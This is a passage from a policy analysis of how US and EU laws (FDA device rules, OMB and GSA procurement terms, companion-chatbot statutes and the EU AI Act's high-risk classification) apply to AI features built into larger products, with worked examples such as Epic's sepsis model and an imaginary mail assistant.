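| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease or stroke | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and previous treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
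| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |

The FDA still oversees the urgent cases because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the software's reasoning, and people tend to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. The type of data and the time available for a decision depend on the feature and its setting, and a maker has less control over them than over an advertisement.

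For the imaginary clinic, though, whether device law applies depends first on how the maker describes the assistant. If the mail company advertised it as a way to spot patients who need urgent help, it would very probably have a device function. The exclusion would not apply, because the decision is urgent and the receptionist is not a licensed health professional. If the company describes the assistant as a way to get through email faster, device law does not apply, even though the receptionist reads the same summary and makes the same decision.

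### A sepsis model in a health record system

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment matters. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic records to US hospitals, built a model into its system to score patients' risk of sepsis. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model, but there was little independent evidence about its accuracy.

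That June, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used the scores it had calculated every 15 minutes for adults admitted to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The sample covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of the stays.

The Michigan researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63.

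At the alert threshold they used, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays:

- Sepsis cases flagged: 843 of 2,552, or 33%
- Sepsis cases missed: 1,709, or 67%
- Flagged stays in which the patient had sepsis: 843 of 6,971, or about one in eight

Doctors had already recognised many of the patients the model flagged. It flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in good time, about one in 38 of the flagged stays.

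Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. The study also covered only one hospital system, so accuracy elsewhere could have been better or worse. Still, much of the gap probably came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and the time when clinicians began treatment, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. A model that learns from doctors' orders can score well by flagging patients whose doctors are already worried.

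These figures describe a model that Epic replaced in 2022. Epic changed how the new version defined the onset of sepsis and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. In 2024, Michigan researchers tested the original model again on data from about 77,000 hospital stays. Its accuracy was 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they included only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, when a warning is most useful.

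The legal position on sepsis alerts has also become clearer. The FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support software listed sepsis alarm software as an example of a device, and the FDA kept the example in January 2026. In April 2024 it authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. If the law regulates each software function separately, it should apply equally to a sepsis alert inside a record system that also handles billing and appointments. But Epic's original sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals before outsiders had tested it widely. Hospitals that already had the record system could turn the model on without the scrutiny that usually comes with buying a new product.

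### Transparency duties for built-in predictions

Another part of the US health department, its health technology office, regulates record systems through certification. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all hospitals use a certified system because they would otherwise lose Medicare money. In December 2023, the office completed a rule that added duties for predictive tools in these systems, which took effect at the start of 2025.

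The trigger is quite different from the FDA's. It covers technology that supports decisions with a model that has learned relationships from training data, whether or not its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. The duties apply if the developer of the certified system supplies the tool as part of it. They don't protect a hospital that buys a model elsewhere and connects it itself. Embedding a tool in a certified system therefore brings it under the law, whereas in many other areas embedding gives a company an argument that the law doesn't apply.

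The developer must give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool, including its purpose, the uses it is unsuitable for, the data behind it, any validation on outside data, its measured performance and its update schedule. The developer must also manage the tool's risks and publish a summary of how it does so. But the rule sets no minimum accuracy. Under these duties, a hospital considering the original sepsis model could have asked why the developer's figure was 0.83 at best and whether anyone outside the company had reproduced it, but it could also have turned the model on without asking.

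In December 2025 the same office proposed to remove these disclosures, which it calls "model cards", as part of a larger cut in certification requirements. Public comment closed on 27 February 2026, and the duties remain in force until a final rule removes them. Repeal would matter most for tools that the FDA does not regulate, such as a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments, because for many of them no other federal rule requires the supplier to disclose how well they work.

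### When the maker's words define the function

Regulating by function works fairly well for products that combine medical and non-medical functions. Hearing aid rules apply to AirPods even though AirPods also play music, and a record system's billing module does not exempt its sepsis alert from device rules. The definition of a function is still a problem, because the FDA defines a function as a purpose, and a maker can often change the stated purpose without changing the software.

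A ban on medical claims can protect people if it changes how they use the product. Suppose 500,000 people wear a blood pressure band, and 4% of them both have hypertension and use the band to decide whether to see a doctor. The band wrongly shows a normal reading to a quarter of that group, so it falsely reassures 5,000 people. If a redesigned dial and more modest advertising cut the 4% to 1%, the number falls to 1,250, and the changes have worked as a safety measure. If the share stays at 4%, the band still has the same medical function. The FDA could find out which happened by surveying wearers before and after the changes, and its regulations already let it consider evidence beyond the maker's claims.

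Claims are an even poorer guide for general-purpose assistants, because their makers need not claim any particular use. The Congressional Research Service notes that the new wellness guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products. A wellness band is not allowed to compare a reading with the threshold for hypertension, but its wearer can type the reading into a chatbot on the same phone and ask whether it is dangerous. Neither the band's maker nor the chatbot's has made a medical claim. The EU AI Act also relies heavily on intended purpose and has a similar problem.

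A regulator could define some functions by their output instead, as the FDA came close to doing in July 2025 when it treated any estimate of blood pressure as medical. Karow's bathroom scale is a fair objection to requiring a full review before sale, but a much weaker objection to a light duty such as publishing the results of accuracy tests. The FDA already expects makers of wellness products to validate readings that resemble clinical ones. Developers of certified record systems currently must publish such results for their predictive tools. Requiring the same of wellness product makers would cost little more and would let doctors and researchers find a bad model before it spread to hundreds of hospitals.

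## What happens when a law exempts or names kinds of product?

A legislature can name kinds of product to exempt or cover, rather than judge every AI feature separately. Congress exempted common commercial products when it legislated on federal purchases of AI. Laws in California and New York cover companion chatbots, which people talk to much as they would to a friend. The federal and state laws treat an assistant inside a larger product very differently, mainly because the federal exemption does not depend on what the assistant can do.

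### An exemption for word processors

The exemption comes from the Advancing American AI Act, part of a defence bill that President Biden signed on 23 December 2022, according to AI Law Wiki's *Advancing American AI Act*. The Act directed the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to bring federal contracts for AI into line with government policy. Its definition of an AI system includes software in which an AI capability "is integrated into another system", but it leaves out any "common commercial product" that has AI built into it, and gives word processors and map navigation as examples.

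ChatGPT was three weeks old at the time. The AI in a word processor mostly corrected spelling and suggested words, and few people would have wanted an agency to test that before buying the program. Software companies have since added assistants that can write a whole document, and the wording of the exemption does not distinguish them from the earlier features.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22, gives agencies two questions for deciding whether a product is exempt:

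1. Is the product widely available to the public for commercial use, rather than specialised or customised for an agency?
2. Does it have substantial non-AI purposes or functions, rather than AI as a primary purpose?

Both answers must be yes. OMB illustrates the test with two word processors. One has substantial non-AI functions and uses AI to suggest text or correct spelling and grammar, so it is probably exempt. The other is "primarily used for its AI functionality", so the memorandum probably covers it.

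An agency must test a covered product before choosing it, as far as practicable. The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the system, using test data that the vendor cannot see, and must protect the agency from becoming dependent on one vendor. The vendor may not train commercial models on the agency's non-public data without consent. These requirements apply to purchases advertised and contracts renewed since about the start of October 2025. The memorandum requires none of this for an exempt product, although agencies' other privacy policies still apply and agencies can always ask for more.

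### When the assistant becomes the reason to buy

Suppose a federal agency buys the imaginary mail program. While the assistant only suggests the end of a sentence, the answer to both questions is clearly yes, and the program is exempt. If the company then lets the assistant send messages and delete folders, the program is still exempt, because the exemption depends on whether it is on general sale and used mainly for ordinary mail, not on what the AI can do.

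Two years later, most new customers buy the program for the assistant. OMB's example is based on how people use the product, which suggests that the memorandum now covers the program. The wording of the second question suggests otherwise, since the program's calendar, folders and search box are still substantial non-AI functions. OMB doesn't explain what happens when a product has both substantial non-AI purposes and a primary AI purpose.

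The answer would depend on a proportion, which could be measured in several ways. In an invented example, the assistant might account for 4% of the program's menu items and 30% of the messages the program sends, and be the main reason 55% of new customers bought it. OMB did not choose a measure or set a percentage. Price is the easiest measure to check, but only when a company also sells an edition without the AI. By Microsoft's Australian prices with and without Copilot, the assistant accounted for 31% of the subscription price, but that figure doesn't settle whether AI is a primary purpose of Word and Excel. The legal article *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, published on JD Supra, concludes that "the exact line remains unclear".

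The mail company knows how often people use the assistant, but the agency usually does not. A company that wants the exemption can quote whichever proportion is lowest. It can also lower the proportion by adding a task list and a notes page, just as making a tool heavier reduced the share of its weight that came from a hazardous chemical in the grip.

The first question can discourage caution. If the company builds a government edition with stricter permissions and better logs, that edition could lose the exemption because it is customised for agency use, while the ordinary edition keeps it. In *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* (2026), OMB also asks agencies to account for their planned purchases of non-commercial products. This gives them another reason to prefer the ordinary edition, so more of the software they buy is likely to pass the first question.

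Under the memorandum, agencies also need to apply the test only when they buy a product or renew a contract, so they do not have to repeat it if an update adds a very different assistant partway through the contract.

### The same features in the government's inventory

OMB takes another approach in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, which requires agencies to list their AI use cases whether the AI is standalone or embedded in another system. It tells agencies that are unsure about a use to include it. The main exceptions are national security systems, intelligence agencies and some research. The Defense Department also does not have to file.

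The unit here is the use case, which OMB defines as a specific scenario in which AI helps an agency do its work. The mail program could therefore appear several times or not at all, depending on what the staff do with it.

OMB recognised that listing every everyday use separately was impracticable, so it named 20 common uses that an agency can report together on one form. They include sorting incoming email, drafting documents, summarising long reports and unlocking a phone by face recognition. The list also includes AI tools in word processors and AI-driven maps for planning routes, both of which Congress gave as examples of exempt products. An agency can therefore buy a word processor without any of M-25-22's checks but may still have to tell the public that its staff use the AI in it. OMB's reason is that the reporting statutes do not let agencies leave such uses out entirely.

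Any use that an agency judges to be "high-impact" must have its own entry. AI is high-impact if its output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, access to government services, life or well-being. For these uses the agency must also state whether it has tested the AI before deployment, assessed its impact and set up monitoring.

This could catch the clinic's problem if the clinic belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Sorting incoming email is on the list of everyday uses. But if staff use the sorted list to decide which patient to call first, the output is probably the main basis for a decision about someone's health, and the use needs its own entry and safeguards. Unlike the mail company, the agency can make this distinction, but someone there has to notice that staff are using a routine tool for medical decisions.

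The published inventories give much more information about how widespread embedded AI is than about its risk. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported 3,611 use cases for 2025, about half of them in pilot or full use. It gives 1,757 for 2024, an increase of 105%, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 2,133 for 2024, an increase of 69%. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the growth likely came from both new uses and better reporting, along with NASA, which reported 425 uses after listing about 18 the year before.

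Agencies listed many uses of embedded assistants, including 102 that ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot, according to Government Executive (2026). The US International Trade Commission (USITC), a small agency that investigates imports, found no covered AI uses apart from off-the-shelf products. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* shows that its staff use Copilot to sort incoming email, summarise meetings and write first drafts, with between 1 and 100 users or licences for each.

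Such an entry does not show which emails Copilot sorts, or how often it puts an urgent one at the bottom. An office that uses it to sort newsletters would have the same entry as one that uses it to sort legal deadlines. Larger agencies also combine entries. The Department of Justice lists a commercial tool once when several divisions use it for the same purpose, and has combined the entries for its litigation software even though the AI features vary. This method is a sensible way to save paperwork, but it makes the inventory depend almost entirely on agencies identifying high-impact uses correctly, and FedScoop found that agencies varied substantially in how they disclosed those uses.

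### From the product to the data

OMB's memoranda bind agencies. They reach vendors only through purchasing regulations and contract terms, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, spent most of 2026 writing such a term, and the term's exemption for embedded AI changed considerably between drafts.

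The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), used the Act's definition of an AI system, which included the exemption. The June draft covered only large language models that process government data. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products, again with word processors and maps as examples. It also exempted models "incidental" to the main purpose of the purchase, but GSA did not define "incidental," as Venable (2026) noted.

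Companies that sell to the government wanted a wider exemption. In the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), they asked when a product becomes "common" and whether large business software with a built-in assistant would qualify. They also objected to the word "embedded", arguing that a product that calls a model on another company's servers presents the same risk as one that contains the model. The Coalition wanted GSA to exempt AI features in any commercial product and to define "incidental" with a bright-line test.

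The Coalition is right that the model's location makes little difference to the risk, but that is as good a reason to cover both arrangements as to exempt both.

GSA moved in the opposite direction. Its final clause, in effect since 19 October 2026, covers purchases of chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document or productivity tools where the language model is "a material feature" and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause doesn't apply if the agency neither needs the model nor uses it on its data. A mail program with its assistant switched off would probably be outside the clause, so the mail company has a reason to offer an off switch that prevents the model from accessing the mailbox.

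Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause also requires a contractor to tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens the AI's safety guardrails, increases its bias or degrades its performance. For embedded AI, this improves on a test that agencies apply only when they buy, because it also covers later updates.

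The term "material" still requires judgment, and GSA has adopted the clause as a policy that it can withdraw, with formal rulemaking to follow. Even so, a vendor can check how its own software works to find out whether a model reads government data, but not to find out whether AI is the primary purpose of a word processor.

### The case for exempting ordinary products

Exempting ordinary products spares agencies much unnecessary work, because nearly all software now contains some AI and most of it poses little risk. Exemptions by product also let vendors tell early whether they are covered, because a company knows that it makes a word processor long before anyone has decided whether its latest feature is risky. Officials who buy software are rarely AI specialists, but they can recognise a word processor, so they can apply such an exemption.

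Bargaining power is another reason. An agency that buys a few hundred copies of a program with millions of users may be unable to persuade the maker to change the contract. The Coalition adds that most contractors build on someone else's model and cannot compel its developer to disclose how the model works or change its terms.

Exempting common commercial products can save money on reviews but miss assistants that act without confirmation. In an invented example, an agency has 300 software products with some AI in them. Thirty have assistants that can send messages or delete files without confirmation, but 25 of those are common commercial products, so the exemption leaves only five to review. A review costs $20,000, and checking whether a product has such an assistant costs $500.

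| What the agency reviews | Products reviewed | Cost | Risky assistants missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every product with AI | 300 | $6,000,000 | 0 |
| Only products outside the exemption | 5 | $100,000 | 25 |
| Only products whose assistants can act without confirmation | 30 | $750,000 | 0 |

The exemption is by far the cheapest approach, and it would be right if the 25 assistants were harmless. Selecting products by what the assistant can do costs $650,000 more, or $26,000 for each additional risky assistant that the agency reviews. That still costs nearly 90% less than reviewing everything, and it avoids reviewing the spelling checkers. EU law has a comparable exemption, also based on function, for AI functions that only add convenience.

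Popularity is also a mixed guide to how much checking a product needs. Other customers may already have found the worst faults in a widely used product, which is a fair reason to check it less. But one bad update to it reaches many more people at once than a fault in a specialised tool.

These arguments concern purchasing and are much weaker for other laws that use the same words. In April 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would establish by statute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate, among other things, the safety and reliability of AI systems. The bill's definition of an AI system contains the exemption for common commercial products almost word for word.

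The Center could still test a general-purpose model by itself, but the definition would exclude an assistant installed in a popular mail program, with access to a mailbox and instructions from the mail company. An evaluator would need to examine that installed assistant to find out whether a stranger's email can make it forward confidential files. Excluding it would save hardly any paperwork, because the Center's evaluations are research and not a condition of sale.

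### Companion chatbots in messaging apps and games

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates one named kind of product, the companion chatbot. The law defines this as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like answers and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The company that offers the chatbot must have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. It must tell people they are talking to AI if they could reasonably think otherwise, and at least every three hours it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

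The legislature wrote three exclusions:

- Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, a business's operations, productivity or technical help.
- Video game characters that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
- Stand-alone voice devices, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor say things likely to provoke an emotional response.

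None of these exempts a chatbot just because it is inside a larger product. If a messaging app adds a chatbot that appears in the contact list, remembers what users tell it and asks how their day went, the law very probably covers it, even though the app is mainly for messages between people. The app's maker could not use the argument that worked for Microsoft in 1998, because how tightly the chatbot fits into the app makes no difference.

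The game exclusion is the most carefully drafted. The law does not cover a shopkeeper in a fantasy game who can discuss only swords and quests. If the studio connects the shopkeeper to a general-purpose model and a lonely teenager can talk to it about their parents' divorce, the exclusion no longer applies. A studio that wants to keep the exclusion has to restrict what the character can discuss, which removes much of the danger that concerned the legislature. Regulators could check the restriction by playing the game and raising other subjects with the character.

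An update can change whether a product is excluded. A smart speaker that sets timers and plays songs is excluded, but it would lose the exclusion if its maker added memory and a warmer personality.

The productivity exclusion is weaker because it depends on the words "used only". The mail company sells its assistant to help people with email, but the underlying model can probably also hold a sympathetic conversation, and some users will start one. The company could argue that the assistant is a productivity tool, and a lawyer for an injured user could reply that people plainly used it for something else. The company doesn't control how people use the assistant, so it can't be sure the exclusion applies.

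New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is narrower. It applies to systems designed to simulate a human relationship by doing three things together: remembering earlier conversations, asking emotional questions without a prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems for customer service or employee productivity, and those "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. They must also remind all users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that.

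| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging-app chatbot that remembers personal conversations but never raises feelings first | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Game character limited to the game | Excluded | Not covered unless it does all three things |
| Smart speaker with no memory of conversations | Excluded if it also avoids emotional responses | Not covered |
| Mail assistant that will also talk about loneliness | Open to argument | Probably excluded |

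In New York, a company can take its chatbot outside the law's scope by removing the unprompted questions while keeping the memory and the personal conversations. The chatbot might then be somewhat less absorbing, but a user in crisis could still confide in it. The words "designed and marketed" also make coverage depend partly on how the company describes its product, the same weakness that WHOOP's blood pressure feature exposed in medical device law.

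California could make its productivity exclusion clearer by modelling it on the game exclusion, so that it covered only assistants limited to the task. The law would then cover many general-purpose assistants, including some that nobody treats as a friend. That seems acceptable because the law's main duties are to tell people that they are talking to a machine and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. A mail assistant with 50 million users should probably have such a plan anyway. The wider coverage would be hard to justify if the law required an expensive audit.

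## What happens when the trigger is the purpose of the AI feature?

The EU AI Act bases most of its safety duties on an AI system's purpose. A hiring tool has the same duties whether a company sells it alone or adds it as a button in an office program, so a company can't avoid them by arguing, as Microsoft did successfully in 1998, that the feature is part of a larger product. But the company that makes the system also defines its purpose and makes the first decision on whether the duties apply. New York City's hiring law, in force since 2023, has a similar weakness, and most of the employers that researchers checked had published nothing under it.

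### Two routes to high-risk status

Apart from its bans, the Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use.

The product route covers goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys, gas appliances and medical devices. The AI must be a safety component of the product or the product itself. That law must also require an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, to assess the product.

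The use route covers the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, in eight areas that include education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The employment purposes include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and apply to systems intended for those tasks. The European Commission's introductory page *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example. The essential services purposes include credit scoring and emergency patient triage.

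The product route does not cover the imaginary mail program. However dangerous a missed chest pain might be, the program's assistant could become high-risk by that route only if the company gave it a medical purpose, making it a medical device. It could become high-risk through the use route if the company intended it to rank job applicants or sort emergency patients.

According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in logging, give deployers clear instructions and make human oversight possible. It must also make the system accurate and secure, run a quality management system, assess the system before release, monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the pre-release assessment itself. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign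 competent people to supervise the system. Some must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems on the list that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. A provider can rely on it if the system is only meant to do one of these things:

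- A narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications.
- Improving work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- Spotting departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's usual grading, without replacing the teacher's judgement.
- Preparing for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing documents.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things like their performance or behaviour. Systems that rank job applicants usually do this, and McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* warns employers that the exception offers them limited relief.

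The fourth item is the hardest to apply to embedded AI. Suppose a mail assistant summarises each job application for a recruiter who then reads only the summaries. An applicant whose main qualification is missing from the summary will probably be rejected, even though the summary looks like preparation. The clinic's receptionist had the same problem with the patient's chest pain. Whether a summary is preparatory depends on how often people go back to the original, which the provider would have to find out from its customers.

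A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasoning before release and register the system in a public EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would give providers a reason to claim the exception too readily, and the legislators kept the registration. But they removed from each entry the countries where the system is on sale and the short summary of the provider's reasons. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but researchers and journalists can now see only which of the four conditions a provider relies on.

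### A boiler with two AI features

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, issued on 19 May 2026, explain how it reads these provisions. Under the draft, the product route applies whether the AI is built into the product or supplied independently, and software updates, add-ons and remote services can all be high-risk. A lift maker that adds AI door control through an update would therefore have the same duties as one that installed it at the factory. To be high-risk, though, AI inside a regulated product must also be a safety component.

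Under the Act, AI is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission illustrates the difference with two AI features that save energy in a home. One adjusts how a gas appliance burns its fuel, and the other learns when the household is at home and schedules the heating accordingly. Neither performs a safety function. But the combustion feature is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault in the feature could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The scheduling feature is not, because a fault would only leave people cold or raise their bills.

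These and other examples from the draft show how the tests work together:

| AI feature | Its purpose | What failure could cause | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion optimiser in a gas boiler | Save energy | Carbon monoxide, fire or explosion | Yes |
| Heating scheduler | Save energy | Discomfort, higher bills | No |
| Door timing in a lift | Run the lift efficiently | Injury to a passenger | Yes |
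| Music recommender in a toy | Entertain | Bad recommendations | No |
| Camera that stops a robot when someone comes near | Prevent injury | Injury to a worker | Yes |

The failure test makes the Act much harder to evade than a law that relies only on the maker's description. A boiler company can call its optimiser an energy-saving feature, but the optimiser is still a safety component if a fault could poison the household. A regulator would check this in the engineering documents, mainly the system's architecture and the analysis of how it can fail. Under American device law, by contrast, WHOOP resolved its dispute by redrawing a dial and still estimates blood pressure.

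A boiler company can still escape the duties by redesigning the product. If a separate valve shut off the gas whenever combustion became unsafe, whatever the AI did, a fault in the optimiser might no longer endanger anyone. The optimiser would then probably not be a safety component, and the household would be safer. Lawmakers should welcome this kind of avoidance, as long as the valve is independent of the AI.

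### The July 2026 amendment

The EU amended the AI Act before its high-risk duties took effect. The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744), has been in force since 27 July 2026. Most of its changes concern high-risk AI, though it also bans AI systems for making sexual deepfakes. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

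The revised definition of a safety component keeps both tests and adds that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The legislators said they revised it because the old wording left providers unsure whether they were covered and could lead to too many systems being classified as high-risk.

New paragraph 1a of Article 6 excludes AI that companies use "solely" for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Paragraph 1a would exclude the boiler's combustion optimiser, which only saves energy, but paragraph 1b makes it a safety component again because its failure would be dangerous. The heating scheduler remains excluded. The draft guidelines predate the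 amendment and quote the old definition, but they already read it in nearly this way, so the amendment mostly turned the Commission's interpretation into law.

Paragraph 1b may leave a gap for property, because it mentions only health and safety, whereas the definition mentions dangers to "persons or property". For example, the heating scheduler might wrongly classify a family's home as vacant and turn off the heating in January, so that the pipes freeze and flood the house. The definition seems to cover that danger, but the scheduler is a convenience feature, and paragraph 1b might not bring it back into scope if nobody was at risk. The Commission could settle this in its final guidelines.

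Paragraph 1c narrows the other half of the product route. An outside assessment no longer counts towards high-risk status if a connected product needs it only because the product might interfere with radio signals.

Under some product laws, including the one on toys, a maker may assess its own product if it applies the relevant technical standards in full. According to the draft, choosing this option doesn't change the classification, which depends on whether the law normally demands closer scrutiny of such a product. The amendment lets makers keep the option, but they must also apply technical standards or official specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements. Few such standards or specifications exist yet.

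### Double regulation or lost safeguards

The amendment's largest structural change was to move machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, which lists EU product laws. For products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's duties apply directly, in addition to the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the duties apply only once the EU writes them into the product law.

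The camera that stops a robot is still high-risk, but nearly all its maker's duties will now come from machinery law. The Commission must add AI requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the requirements the Act sets for the system itself and the Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

Manufacturers, including the members of Germany's engineering association VDMA, had complained for years of double regulation. A robot maker would have had to satisfy two laws, each with its own definition of a safety component, and possibly two sets of technical standards. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, already requires an outside assessment of certain safety systems that use machine learning, including those embedded in a larger machine. Robot assessors also know more about injuries such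 as crushed hands than a general AI authority does.

The legislators partly rejected this argument. They wrote that product laws don't cover AI-specific risks, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks by outsiders, and that companies can already add these risks to their existing risk management. This answers the complaint about paperwork well, but the complaint about conflicting requirements less well, because a company can combine two sets of paperwork more easily than it can reconcile two definitions. Medical device makers asked for the same treatment as machinery and did not get it. Instead, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a Section A product law gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the matching AI Act duties.

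Critics saw the amendment as a retreat. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations described the Commission's simplification plans, which also covered data protection, as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent people to supervise them and to tell workers before using them at work, but the new machinery requirements do not have to reflect those duties. A factory that uses the robot camera must still follow workplace safety law, but any AI-specific protection for its workers depends on what the maker writes in the instructions.

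The change to safety components probably had a much smaller effect, because paragraph 1b keeps the test that covers the most dangerous features. A longer delay affects far more systems. Duties for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and duties for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Part of the reason for the delay is that companies did not have the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one standard, on quality management. Kaplow's economics supports some delay. The Act's requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, are standards in the legal sense, and without technical standards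 each company would pay to work out what they mean.

The delay also creates a permanent exemption for systems already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment company that releases a tool for ranking applicants in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without any of these duties, while a competitor that releases a similar tool in January 2028 would have to meet them all. The main exception is for systems used by public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. For embedded AI, the reach of the exemption depends heavily on which changes count as significant. Integrators often replace the model behind a feature, and if that didn't count, the exemption would cover a different system from the one first released.

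### An assistant described as good for anything

The use route depends on intended purpose, which is hard to apply to an assistant with no particular purpose. DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk, because people can use them for anything.

The draft guidelines make the provider responsible for excluding high-risk uses. If the provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses, the European Commission will treat them as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The system is then high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote it.

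Suppose the mail company advertises its assistant as "help with everything in your inbox". An employer receives 200 applications by email and asks the assistant for the five best. This use is easy and foreseeable, so the assistant would be high-risk even though the mail company never mentioned hiring. To avoid that, the company would have to exclude hiring and the other listed uses in its instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. If a single advertisement showed a recruiter ranking applicants, the exclusion would probably fail.

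The draft guidelines' approach is stricter than New York State's law on AI companions, which excludes products that companies design and market mainly for efficiency. Under the guidelines, saying nothing counts against the company. Regulators can also check the documents with little effort, without access to the software.

But the draft does not require the assistant to refuse when someone asks it to rank applicants, so the exclusion can exist only in the company's documents. Suppose 10,000 employers use the mail assistant this way, and a tenth of them notice the exclusion and stop. The other 9,000 continue, but the mail company has no high-risk duties. The Act can make an employer the provider if it gives an assistant a new, high-risk purpose, so the law would replace one large provider with as many as 9,000 small ones, few of which would know they were providers. California's exclusion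 for video game characters works better because it depends on what the character can discuss. The Commission could similarly count an exclusion only if the assistant usually declines the excluded requests, which a regulator could test with invented applications.

The draft does block some other ways to avoid the obligations. A company might split a hiring assistant into one part that reads applications, another that scores them and a third that writes to successful applicants, then argue that no part makes the decision. According to Freshfields, the guidelines would assess the parts as one system, and would treat AI agents that work together the same way. Only separate components that do strictly procedural or preparatory work can avoid the obligations.

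Embedding does affect who supervises the assistant. Since the amendment, the Commission's AI Office alone has supervised most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would generally supervise Gemini in Gmail. The imaginary mail company licenses its model, so a national authority would supervise its assistant, even if the two assistants were almost identical.

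This could still change. The guidelines are not binding, although Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. The Commission had not published them by late November.

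### What employers in New York decided for themselves

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, gives some evidence of what happens when companies classify their own tools. The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

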